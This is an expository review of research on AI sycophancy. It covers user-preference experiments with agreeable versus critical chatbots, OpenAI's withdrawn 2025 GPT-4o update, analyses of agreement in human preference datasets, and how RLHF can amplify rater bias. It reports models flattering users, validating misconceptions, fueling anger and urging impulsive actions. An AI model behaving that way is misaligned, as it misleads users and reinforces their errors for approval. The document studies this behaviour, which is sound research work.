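If flattery works because people want to think well of themselves, it may work less well in cultures where that wish is weaker. In a 2007 meta-analysis, Steven Heine and Takeshi Hamamura found that Westerners self-enhanced, or saw themselves too favorably, more than East Asians did, by an average d of 0.84 across 91 comparisons. Within their own cultures, Westerners showed a clear self-serving bias (0.87) and East Asians showed none (−0.01). Asian Americans fell in between (0.52).

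East Asians did show self-enhancement on one kind of measure. When researchers asked them to compare themselves with the average person, they also rated themselves above average. Heine and Hamamura discounted this result because people tend to rate almost any individual above the group average, even someone they have no reason to favor.

Constantine Sedikides and colleagues disagreed in an exchange of meta-analyses that continued into 2007. They argued that people everywhere self-enhance on the traits they consider important. Westerners tend to overrate themselves on traits such as independence, and East Asians on traits such as loyalty and cooperation. A researcher who averages across all traits, or asks only about those Westerners value, would miss this. The dispute is partly about whether comparisons with the average person are a fair measure, so more studies of the same kind will not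 settle it.

If Heine and Hamamura are right, compliments might have less effect on Japanese raters than on American ones. If Sedikides and colleagues are right, compliments might work equally well in both countries but would have to be about different qualities. Neither prediction follows directly, because people can be modest about themselves and still enjoy praise from others. Where polite praise is routine, people might also learn to discount it, much as they may discount hedges in Japanese.

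In 1971, Byrne and colleagues reported that people from several countries, including Japan, India and Mexico, were more attracted to strangers with similar attitudes. In 2009, Heine and two colleagues found that similarity had a weaker effect among Japanese people than among Canadians. Similarity may therefore increase attraction in many cultures, but by different amounts. Both studies examined attraction, so they don't show whether culture changes how much agreement makes an adviser seem competent. The dot experiments took place at a British university and did not compare cultures.

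Du and colleagues suggest that collectivist settings may encourage sycophancy from AI systems, as a sign of loyalty and social affirmation, while people in individualist settings care more about authenticity. This hypothesis is part of a theoretical model that they propose for later testing. A test would need to separate how much models flatter users from how much raters like flattery. A model might flatter users more in Korean than in English because it learned from more deferential text, even if Korean raters liked flattery no better than anyone else. To measure raters' preferences, researchers would have to show people in each country the same answers with and without a compliment, once in reply to their own prompts and once in reply to someone else's.

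## Choosing between agreeable and critical chatbots

Since 2025, several research groups have tested whether people prefer chatbots that agree with them, and their results seem to conflict. Two groups found that people favored agreeable chatbots. A third found that people slightly disliked extra agreement. A fourth found that people disliked a critical assistant but did not favor an especially agreeable one. The groups compared different kinds of chatbots, which may explain some of the apparent conflict.

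### Approval against criticism or neutrality

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on advice about personal conflicts. In one, 804 people each imagined being the poster in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but OpenAI's GPT-4o had taken their side. Participants read either GPT-4o's reply or a version rewritten to agree with the forum. In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had told the model to treat the user's actions either as justified and morally acceptable or as unjustified and unacceptable.

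In both experiments, people rated the approving replies about 9% higher in quality and rated their likelihood of using the model again 13% higher. The version published in *Science*, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), added an experiment with 801 people and reported quality differences of 9 to 15%. In that experiment, approval raised a reply's rating by 0.90 points on a seven-point scale, and the belief that a person had written the reply raised it by 0.64 points.

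Approval also affected how people saw their conflicts. After the live chats, people who had talked to the approving model rated their own behavior about one point more right on a seven-point scale and were less willing to apologize or make amends.

None of the traits that Cheng and colleagues tested, including personality, attitudes toward AI and experience with it, reliably changed the effect of approval on ratings. Each experiment had about 800 people, so it could still have missed small differences between groups.

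The critical model in the live chats condemned whatever the user had done, so some of its low ratings may have been fair. The criticism in the other experiments was better supported because it followed the forum's judgment, and people still preferred approval. But none of the three experiments included a chatbot that took no side. Cheng and colleagues found that people often interpreted "neutral" replies as approval.

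The difference in quality ratings was no larger for people's own conflicts (0.46 points) than for imagined ones (0.64 and 0.90). A paid rater might therefore also favor approval of someone else's behavior, at least if she imagines herself in that person's place. Cheng and colleagues told participants to do this, but a rater reading a stranger's prompt might not.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, used GPT-4o to create three chatbots. The sycophantic one supported the user's views, the neutral one presented several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one questioned the user's views. In one experiment, 500 people briefly discussed a personal situation with each chatbot, unlabelled and in random order, then chose the one they would most like to keep talking to.

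The sycophantic chatbot won 54.6% of the choices, compared with the 33% expected if all three were equally popular. The reported test statistic implies that the other two received 125 and 102 choices, but doesn't show which received more. People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say its advice was the most objective.

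Another of the group's experiments suggests the same distinction between support and information. In it, 391 people each talked to either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot and rated the support it gave. The sycophantic chatbot scored higher on emotional support (d = 0.54) and on validation and recognition of the user's strengths (d = 0.73), but not reliably higher on practical advice and new perspectives (d = 0.07).

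In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, those assigned to a sycophantic chatbot felt more understood from the start than those assigned to a neutral one, and the difference grew. They also found their conversations more helpful. A rater who calls an answer "more helpful" may therefore partly mean that it made her feel understood. By the end, though, people with the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their offline social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70).

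### More agreement than usual

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether people want more agreement than ordinary chatbots provide. Each of 1,510 American adults completed 10 of 30 decision tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger, choosing investments or estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. In about two thirds of the tasks, they then talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes before deciding.

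The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2. The baseline version's instructions were meant to make it behave like a consumer assistant. The more sycophantic version had one extra instruction, to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. On average, 62% of the considerations that even the baseline raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version.

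People rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot for a later task. The researchers carried out one of these choices for 1% of participants, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in choices runs from about 3 points less likely to 0.1 points more likely, so any demand for extra agreement in these tasks is probably very small.

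One reason may be that extra agreement left less room for useful information. On tasks with a correct answer, talking to the baseline chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic version seemed to help less, although the difference was not always statistically significant. People also rated GPT-5.2 as more useful than GPT-4o by 0.18 points, a larger difference than extra agreement made.

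Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to users' "bliss point," the amount of validation people like best. They did not test a chatbot less agreeable than the baseline, so their results do not show that people dislike sycophancy in general.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared a baseline version of GPT-5.4-mini with one more critical version and two more agreeable ones. The baseline had no special instructions about agreement. They instructed the critical, accuracy-first version to judge claims on their merits and disagree when appropriate. The mildly sycophantic version affirmed the user before gently raising concerns, and the strongly sycophantic one never said the user was wrong. Each of the 200 participants used one version to discuss three policy proposals, such as a four-day workweek.

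Naveed and Fain also tested the versions without human participants, including one test in which a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The table shows how often each version ended with the correct answer. It also shows how much higher people in the policy discussions rated each version than the accuracy-first version, on five-point scales.

| Version | Correct after pressure | Difference in respect | Difference in satisfaction |
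|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 81.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 0.81 | 0.52 |

"Respect" means how respectfully people thought the chatbot treated their viewpoint. All differences from the accuracy-first version were statistically significant. The two sycophantic versions did not differ reliably from the baseline on either measure.

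Satisfaction seems to level off as chatbots become more agreeable. In another test, the accuracy-first version agreed with a user's stated view 54.8% of the time, the baseline 71.7% and the strongly sycophantic version 89.5%. Agreement rose by about the same amount at each step (17 and 18 percentage points), but satisfaction rose by 0.64 points at the first step and fell by 0.12 at the second. The comparison is rough because the tests used different questions from the policy discussions.

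Naveed and Fain's evidence that extra sycophancy gained nothing is also less precise than Conlon and Schwardmann's. With about 50 people per version, they could easily have missed a gain of a quarter of a point. Satisfaction with the baseline averaged 4.41 out of 5, which left little room for improvement. Such a ceiling cannot explain Conlon and Schwardmann's result, because their participants rated the chatbots' usefulness at only 3.5 out of 5 on average.

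People who marked down the accuracy-first version may not have been rejecting better help. In a second experiment, 198 people drafted two emails and revised them using feedback from one of the four versions. Those with the accuracy-first version added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the baseline and 7 for the mildly sycophantic version. But when another AI model graded the final emails, their quality did not differ reliably.

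### Why the results differ

The table puts the main comparisons side by side.

| Study | More agreeable chatbot | Less agreeable chatbot | How people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Approving | Disapproving | Rated one | Approving one rated 9 to 15% higher |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic | Neutral or challenging | Chose among three | 54.6% chose the sycophantic one |
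| Naveed and Fain | Baseline | Accuracy-first | Rated one | Baseline rated higher |
| Naveed and Fain | Sycophantic | Baseline | Rated one | No reliable difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | More sycophantic | Baseline | Rated several | More sycophantic one rated slightly lower |

The choice of comparison chatbot explains the pattern well. People preferred the more agreeable chatbot when the alternative agreed less than an ordinary assistant does, but not when the alternative was an ordinary assistant. The approving model in Cheng and colleagues' live chats endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, so their experiment resembles a comparison between an ordinary assistant and a much harsher one.

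The neutral chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' study was also less agreeable than GPT-4o usually is. The model tends to affirm users by default, so the researchers used a second pass to remove validating language from its replies. Their results show that people prefer affirmation to its absence, but not that they want more of it than ordinary assistants provide.

Whether people rate one chatbot or compare several does not explain the conflict. People favored agreement over criticism both when each rated a single chatbot and when they chose among three. Naveed and Fain collected single ratings, Conlon and Schwardmann collected repeated ones, and extra agreement brought no benefit in either. The format could still affect how strong a preference is.

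The kind of task is harder to rule out as an explanation for the different findings. The studies that found the clearest preference for agreement involved personal problems, while the most precise evidence against a demand for extra agreement comes from economic decisions, where most people have little pride at stake. Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar preference across the personal topics people chose, but they did not test impersonal topics. Conlon and Schwardmann themselves suggest that sycophancy may have stronger effects on choices that involve a person's identity or ego.

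The policy discussions are some evidence against this explanation, because participants disliked the accuracy-first version and gained nothing from extra sycophancy on the same topics. But someone describing a divorce may want more reassurance than someone discussing plastic bags. None of these experiments compared an ordinary assistant with a more sycophantic one on personal conflicts. Adding an unmodified assistant and one that approved even more often to Cheng and colleagues' live chats would provide that comparison.

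### Disliking disagreement or missing affirmation

These results may mean that people penalize disagreement more than they reward extra flattery. Naveed and Fain's ratings fit this well, but in Ibrahim and colleagues' study, people felt less supported by a neutral chatbot, which did not disagree with anyone, than by a sycophantic one. So affirmation seems to have some appeal beyond the absence of criticism.

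The two less popular chatbots, one neutral and one challenging, were chosen about equally often, which also suggests that a dislike of disagreement does not fully explain people's choices. If people strongly disliked being challenged, far fewer should have chosen the challenging chatbot than the neutral one. This evidence is limited because people named only their favorite, so those who chose the sycophantic chatbot might still have ranked the challenging one last.

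People may instead expect a certain amount of affirmation and give lower ratings to a chatbot that provides less, whether it disagrees or just withholds support. This would be consistent with research on flattery, which suggests that people enjoy praise even when it carries little information. It would also explain why extra affirmation has little effect once a chatbot meets the expectation.

The accuracy-first version's manner may also have counted against it. It was instructed to push back directly, skip unnecessary praise, keep its answers short and stay respectful. Naveed and Fain caution that they cannot separate the effects of disagreement and tone. Cheng and colleagues made some replies warm and informal and others machine-like, and found that tone had no reliable effect on rated quality. A friendlier tone may therefore not be enough to make people welcome criticism.

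That experiment did not test whether a critic can win people over by acknowledging what they got right. The woman who boils her water to remove lead might accept a correction more readily if it first said she was right to worry. Researchers could test this by asking people to rate the same correction with and without that opening, alongside an answer that wrongly approves of boiling. If the opening closed most of the gap in ratings, developers could make correct answers more popular without making them less accurate.

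The leveling off would limit how far people's votes push a model toward agreement during training. Votes against blunt corrections could still teach it to avoid correcting people, but it would not learn to gush, because people would not prefer gushing answers to ordinary ones. A model that agrees as much as people like may also be far from accurate. The baseline in Naveed and Fain's study was as popular as the sycophantic versions, yet it ended with a wrong answer about 40% of the time when a simulated user pressed it.

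The level of agreement people prefer may not be a fixed feature of human psychology. Conlon and Schwardmann compared their baseline with 54 other models and found that all of them favored the user's leaning. They say that their results are consistent with companies having already adjusted models to suit users. People may also have grown used to the amount of validation assistants provide, in which case their preferences could shift if assistants changed.

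### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had relied partly on user approval both to train and to test the update.

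During training, OpenAI added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers. Most of these ratings presumably came from people judging answers to their own prompts, who are most directly exposed to flattery.

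Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their responses with those of users on the old version. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and how people used the product. Users seemed to like the update, and OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good too. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and the launch process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI decided to launch the update because users had responded well.

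The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By April 27, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on April 28. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

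The A/B test is weak evidence about how much agreement users want. People seemed to like a model that was more sycophantic than the one it replaced, which appears to conflict with the idea that demand for agreement levels off. But the update also included changes to memory and more recent data, so they may have liked it for other reasons. OpenAI published no figures from the test and described its account of the causes as an early assessment. The case is better evidence that a company can measure approval in several ways and still miss a problem that some of its testers had begun to notice.

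Longer tests might not have caught the problem either. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, people felt more understood by the sycophantic chatbot as the weeks passed. After the withdrawal, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking launches over concerns about a model's behavior even when A/B tests looked good.

### American participants and a worldwide product

About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time of the update, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledged that a single default personality could not suit everyone across so many cultures. The experiments described here cannot show how preferences differ between countries, because all four research groups recruited people in the United States through the online platform Prolific. Conlon and Schwardmann matched their sample to the adult population by age, gender and race, but 59% of their participants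 had a four-year college degree, compared with 34% of American adults.

The American results may not generalize, because people elsewhere might want a different amount of affirmation, or the same amount expressed in different words. Cheng and colleagues caution that their findings probably reflect American social norms. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the effects of sycophantic chatbots could differ in size, or even in direction, where people have other expectations about social support. A test of the leveling off would need at least three versions of a chatbot in each country: the local default, a less agreeable version and a more agreeable one. A test with only two could show a strong preference or none, depending on which two it used.

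What people say they want from a chatbot may not predict how they rate one. In an international survey that Naveed and Fain cite, people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. But the Americans in Naveed and Fain's own experiment were least satisfied with the chatbot version that had done best at sticking to correct answers.

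## Agreement in three collections of human preference votes

People in the chatbot experiments favored answers that took their side over answers that criticized them. But developers train reward models on large collections of votes, most of which concern ordinary questions rather than staged disagreements. Some of these collections are public, so researchers can check whether the answers raters chose agreed more with the user. The results are hard to interpret because users are often right, and a good answer will then agree with them.

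### Early evidence from Anthropic's votes

An early analysis by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a collection of votes by crowdworkers that Anthropic published in 2022. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature helps an answer win when the other features are equal:

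$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here φᵢ is 1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if they have the same amount. The regression estimates the weight αᵢ from the votes.

The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out votes, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same collection. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. An increase of that size, from 50% to 56%, corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.24. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors, though not always the best. Truthfulness also helped an answer win.

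The regression adjusts for truthfulness, but only as GPT-4 judged it. If GPT-4 missed some errors, answers that agreed with well-informed users would still have had an advantage in accuracy, which would have appeared in the regression as an effect of agreement.

Sharma and colleagues therefore also ran a test with 266 known misconceptions. About half came from the TruthfulQA benchmark and a podcast about health myths, and the rest came from GPT-4. For each, a simulated user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. One kind of answer agreed persuasively, another corrected the user and explained the error, and a third corrected the user without explanation.

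Five crowdworkers compared the agreeing answer with the explained correction for each misconception. They had no internet access and were judging answers to someone else's question. They usually preferred the correction, but less often for misconceptions that Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, had rated as more likely to be true.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 gave a similar result, rating the persuasive falsehood above the unexplained correction 95% of the time. It usually rated the explained correction above the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions it still rated the falsehood higher 45% of the time. Much of the appeal of the agreeing answers may therefore have come simply from their including reasons, which fits the earlier finding that people trust answers with explanations more.

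The test was deliberately hard. To imitate a very capable sycophantic model, the researchers generated 4,096 agreeing answers for each misconception and kept the one that another reward model scored highest. They did not select the corrections this way. The results show that well-written falsehoods can fool raters who cannot look things up, but they do not show how often ordinary answers fool them.

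### Separating warranted from unwarranted agreement

Sharma and colleagues could not tell from their regression whether raters rewarded agreement when the user was wrong. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined this in three collections of human preference votes, using an AI grader that first judges the user's claims.

The grader, normally Google's Gemini 3 Flash, gives each claim one of seven labels: valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. The last label covers private experience, such as "My boss yelled at me today." The grader then scores how the answer treats the claim, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. Asking a clarifying question scores 2, and leaving out a relevant concern scores 4. Fixed rules then combine the label and the score to flag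 answers that fail to challenge a claim that needs correction or that strongly challenge a valid one.

The invented examples below apply this scheme to the water question.

| User's claim | What the answer does | Agreeability | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling kills germs | Confirms it | 6 | None |
| Boiling kills germs | Says it doesn't | 0 | Unwarranted objection |
| Boiling removes lead | Gives a boiling time | 5 | Unwarranted agreement |
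| Boiling removes lead | Says it doesn't | 0 | None |

A simple count of agreement would barely distinguish the first answer from the third. The scheme also identifies an answer that helps the user act on a mistake without ever saying she is right.

The same distinction applies to moral questions. In one of the paper's examples, a landlord ignored black mold for six months and the tenant's daughter fell ill. The tenant now plans to ruin the landlord's ratings by posting fake reviews from several accounts. An answer can share the tenant's anger and suggest an honest review without endorsing the fake ones.

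### How much more agreeable the chosen answers were

Besides HH-RLHF, the researchers used votes from Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a collection whose raters came from five countries. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each collection and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. Community Alignment's raters chose among four answers, so the researchers compared the chosen answer with each of the other three. The table shows how often the chosen answer was more agreeable than the one it was compared with, equally agreeable, or less agreeable.

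| Collection | More | Less | Margin | Equal | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 39.6% | 18,060 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 51.8% | 12,759 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 69.8% | 32,891 |

The margin is the "more" column minus the "less" column, in percentage points before rounding. It shrinks when the two answers in many pairs are equally agreeable, even if raters care just as much about agreement in the remaining pairs. Excluding the equal pairs, raters chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Equal pairs explain the difference in margin between HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, but raters in Community Alignment favored agreement less.

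Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the overall preference for agreement as weak and often largest where agreement is appropriate. Chosen answers were flagged for unwarranted agreement slightly more often than rejected ones, by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment.

These differences are also small partly because in most pairs both answers were flagged or neither was. The next table, calculated from the paper's figures, shows how often raters chose the flagged answer when only one of the two was flagged.

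| Collection | Chose the answer with unwarranted agreement | Chose the answer with unwarranted objection |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 58% | 41% |
| Chatbot Arena | 55% | 26% |
| Community Alignment | 50% | 39% |

Raters tended to reject answers that wrongly challenged a user, but no collection showed a similar tendency against answers that wrongly agreed. In HH-RLHF, raters chose answers that wrongly agreed somewhat more than half the time. A reward model trained on these votes would learn to avoid needless objections but not needless agreement.

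The table cannot show that agreement caused the votes. An answer that wrongly agreed might also have been clearer or more useful in other ways. Someone who asks for help with a plan may prefer an answer that helps but overlooks a flaw over one that only criticizes.

### Where the preference was strongest

The size of the preference depended on what the user had claimed. The table shows the margin for some of the combinations in the paper.

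| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, raters favored agreement with invalid moral claims much less than agreement with valid factual ones, as one would hope. Chatbot Arena raters did the reverse, and their largest margin in this table was for agreement with invalid moral claims. Community Alignment raters slightly favored the answer that agreed less with invalid moral claims.

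The Arena figure should be treated with caution because the paper gives only a minimum of 100 pairs for each of these combinations. With 100 pairs, half of them equally agreeable, the 95% margin of error would be about 13 points either way. The Chatbot Arena figure would still differ from zero by more than that margin, but the much smaller HH-RLHF and Community Alignment figures could be due to chance unless they come from far more pairs.

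The grader also recorded how open each user seemed to disagreement. When users made valid claims, the margins were larger if they seemed closed to disagreement (21.8 points in Chatbot Arena, 19.3 in HH-RLHF and 8.6 in Community Alignment) than if they seemed open to it (13.4, 13.9 and 3.2). Raters may sensibly think that a person who wants support should not have to argue for a correct claim. In Chatbot Arena, the person who wrote the prompt casts the vote, so a defensive tone could also be a sign that the rater dislikes contradiction.

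High stakes did not consistently make raters more critical. In HH-RLHF, the margin fell from 12.5 points for low-stakes claims to 2.9 for high-stakes claims, but in Chatbot Arena it rose from 7.8 to 16.3. It stayed below 2 in Community Alignment.

### Countries, instructions and prompts

The three collections differ in too many ways for their results to isolate the effect of country, so they do not establish that an international group of raters is less fond of agreement.

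The raters had different roles. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers were asked to choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. In Chatbot Arena, users compared answers to their own questions. Community Alignment was designed to study differences in values, so its raters may have thought more about what a good answer should do than about which one pleased them.

The questions also differed across the collections. About 92% of HH-RLHF examples included a factual claim, compared with 59% in Community Alignment. Claims about the user's own character or abilities appeared in 37% of Community Alignment examples, 13% of HH-RLHF examples and 10% of Chatbot Arena examples. Chatbot Arena's answers differed too, because each pair usually came from two different models. The more agreeable answer may therefore sometimes have won because a better model wrote it.

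In the English-language part of Community Alignment, the margin was 0.7 points, so translation does not explain why the whole collection shows so little preference for agreement. The paper also reports results for American raters by type of claim. Weighting the categories by size gives an average margin of about −1 point, though this estimate is rough because some pairs count more than once and the paper leaves out the smallest categories. American raters working under Community Alignment's conditions therefore did not show the preference for agreement found in HH-RLHF.

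This suggests that instructions, questions or available answers mattered more than nationality. Nationality may still have an effect, because the paper gives no separate results for the other four countries. Even among the Americans, the margin for invalid factual claims was 10.1 points. That figure is imprecise because it comes from 375 pairs, or about 125 choices among four answers, but it is a reason not to assume that these raters always resisted false claims.

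As another possible explanation for Chatbot Arena's results, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias toward agreement is stronger when raters wrote the prompt themselves, because a person who holds a misconception then judges the answers that address it. Chatbot Arena's large margin for invalid moral claims fits this conjecture, but a difference in the questions or models could also explain it. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same pairs of answers to prompt writers and outsiders in several countries, with the same instructions for everyone.

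Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that more representative groups of raters might favor corrections more often. Three of them also helped create Community Alignment, which compares well in their analysis. An independent replication would be useful, although this overlap doesn't make the result wrong.

### A model as the judge

All these results depend on an AI grader, which might share the biases under study, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked it against human labels. Three of them labeled 299 answers for unwarranted agreement, discussed the cases where they differed, and then each chose their final labels. The grader matched the majority on 92% of the answers. In the other 24, the grader flagged unwarranted agreement and the majority did not. The grader also matched expert labels on 93% of another 99 answers.

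The grader therefore seems to flag agreement too often. If its false alarms are equally common among chosen and rejected answers, they make any difference between the two harder to detect but don't favor either. A model might instead miss a misconception that it shares with the raters, and the authors' labels would not reveal this if the authors shared it too.

Two other graders, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged many of the same answers. Any two of the three graders gave the same verdict on which answer in a pair was more agreeable, or whether the two were equal, for only 54 to 61% of pairs. The overall pattern was still the same, with margins of 7.1 to 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 to 10.2 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 to 3.4 in Community Alignment. The direction of the margins is more reliable than their exact size, and results for narrow types of claim are less certain than the overall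 margins.

### How training can enlarge a small preference

A preference of 59% to 41% looks modest, but optimization can turn it into a large change in behavior. Shapira and colleagues analyze the usual aim of RLHF, which is to raise the average reward while staying close to the original model. Developers subtract a penalty for departure, partly because the reward model is less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of text. The aim is to maximize

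$$\text{average reward} - w \times \text{departure from the original model}$$

where w is the penalty weight, and a standard measure called the Kullback-Leibler divergence gives the departure. In theory, the best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(reward/w), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For two answers whose rewards differ by d, this means

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times e^{d/w}$$

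Raters chose the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of all HH-RLHF pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this implies a reward gap of ln(35.5/24.9), or about 0.35. With a penalty weight of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the more agreeable answer by about 35.

The table shows the result for a model that originally gives the agreeable answer 10% of the time. It repeats the calculation for Community Alignment, where the reward gap is about 0.10.

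| Penalty weight | Agreeable answers after training, HH-RLHF | Agreeable answers after training, Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 79% | 23% |

With a weak penalty, even a slight preference can have a noticeable effect. The effect also depends on how often the original model gives the agreeable answer. If it does so only 0.1% of the time, multiplying the odds of that answer by 35 raises the rate to just over 3%.

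The calculation's most important assumption is that the answers are otherwise equal. Real corrections may also win votes because they are accurate or explain more. If accuracy adds 0.5 to a correction's reward, the agreeable answer has a net disadvantage of about 0.15, and the same training reduces its share from 10% to about 2.5%. Whether training makes a model more sycophantic depends on this net difference, so raters can prefer agreement without the trained model agreeing more.

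The calculation also assumes that every pair has the same reward gap, that the reward model reproduces the votes exactly and that training reaches the theoretical optimum. The 35.5% figure for HH-RLHF includes agreement with users who were right. For pairs in which only one answer contained unwarranted agreement, the votes imply a gap of about 0.32, which would multiply the odds by 24 under the same assumptions. These figures illustrate how optimization works and do not forecast how any particular assistant will behave.

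Shapira and colleagues tested the direction of the effect with publicly available reward models. They added user pressure to factual questions, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts.

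They then let a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers, which optimizes more strongly for reward, made the chosen answer more sycophantic on prompts where endorsement had the higher average reward, and less sycophantic on the others. An average over all prompts could hide both changes.

Results from Claude 2 were similarly mixed. Sharma and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made the model more likely to praise work that users said they liked and to repeat users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. But when they used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an older model, the chosen answers repeated those mistakes less often. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed to it.

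Some developers replace human votes with an AI judge that follows written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with such judges, choosing 20 values that seemed likely to favor agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony. One set of criteria favored answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong." After 1,000 training steps, models whose judges emphasized these values gave unwarranted agreement 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the judges emphasized the opposite.

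The difference had grown during training from 0.3 points after ten steps, but the final odds differed by a factor of only about 1.13. A real training run can therefore produce a much smaller change than the idealized calculation predicts. This does not contradict the formula, because the experiment used different rewards and may have stopped well short of the optimum. With 20 randomly chosen values, the effects went in both directions.

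Shapira and colleagues also calculated the smallest change to the reward that would prevent training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. In the simple example above, this change would subtract the 0.35-point bonus from agreeing answers whenever the user was wrong. It could reduce the effect of rater bias without changing the raters, but developers would need a reliable way to detect when the user is wrong. The researchers did not test the correction in a full training run.

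### Whether votes record settled preferences

Reward model training uses each vote as evidence of what a rater prefers. But a rater who has read two unfamiliar answers may have no firm preference between them. She still has to choose, and an easily noticed feature such as agreement could determine her vote.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how well raters know their own choices, using a method called choice blindness. Petter Johansson and colleagues had developed the method by asking people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, secretly swapping the photographs, and asking them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened and often gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

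In Wu's experiment, 50 online participants compared pairs of AI answers. After each choice, they had to justify it on a new page that showed only the chosen answer. On four trials per person, the page instead showed the rejected answer under a heading that labeled it as the participant's choice. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

One participant chose an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then swapped in the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Other participants didn't report the swap but gave reasons that fit their original choice, so they seem to have remembered something of it.

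This is direct evidence that people can give unreliable reasons for their votes, but weaker evidence that the votes themselves were arbitrary. A rater can have a good reason for choosing an answer and forget the answer's wording a minute later, especially if the two answers were similar. She may also trust the page more than her memory, or notice the swap and not bother to report it. In ordinary rating work nobody swaps the answers, so the original vote would be recorded correctly.

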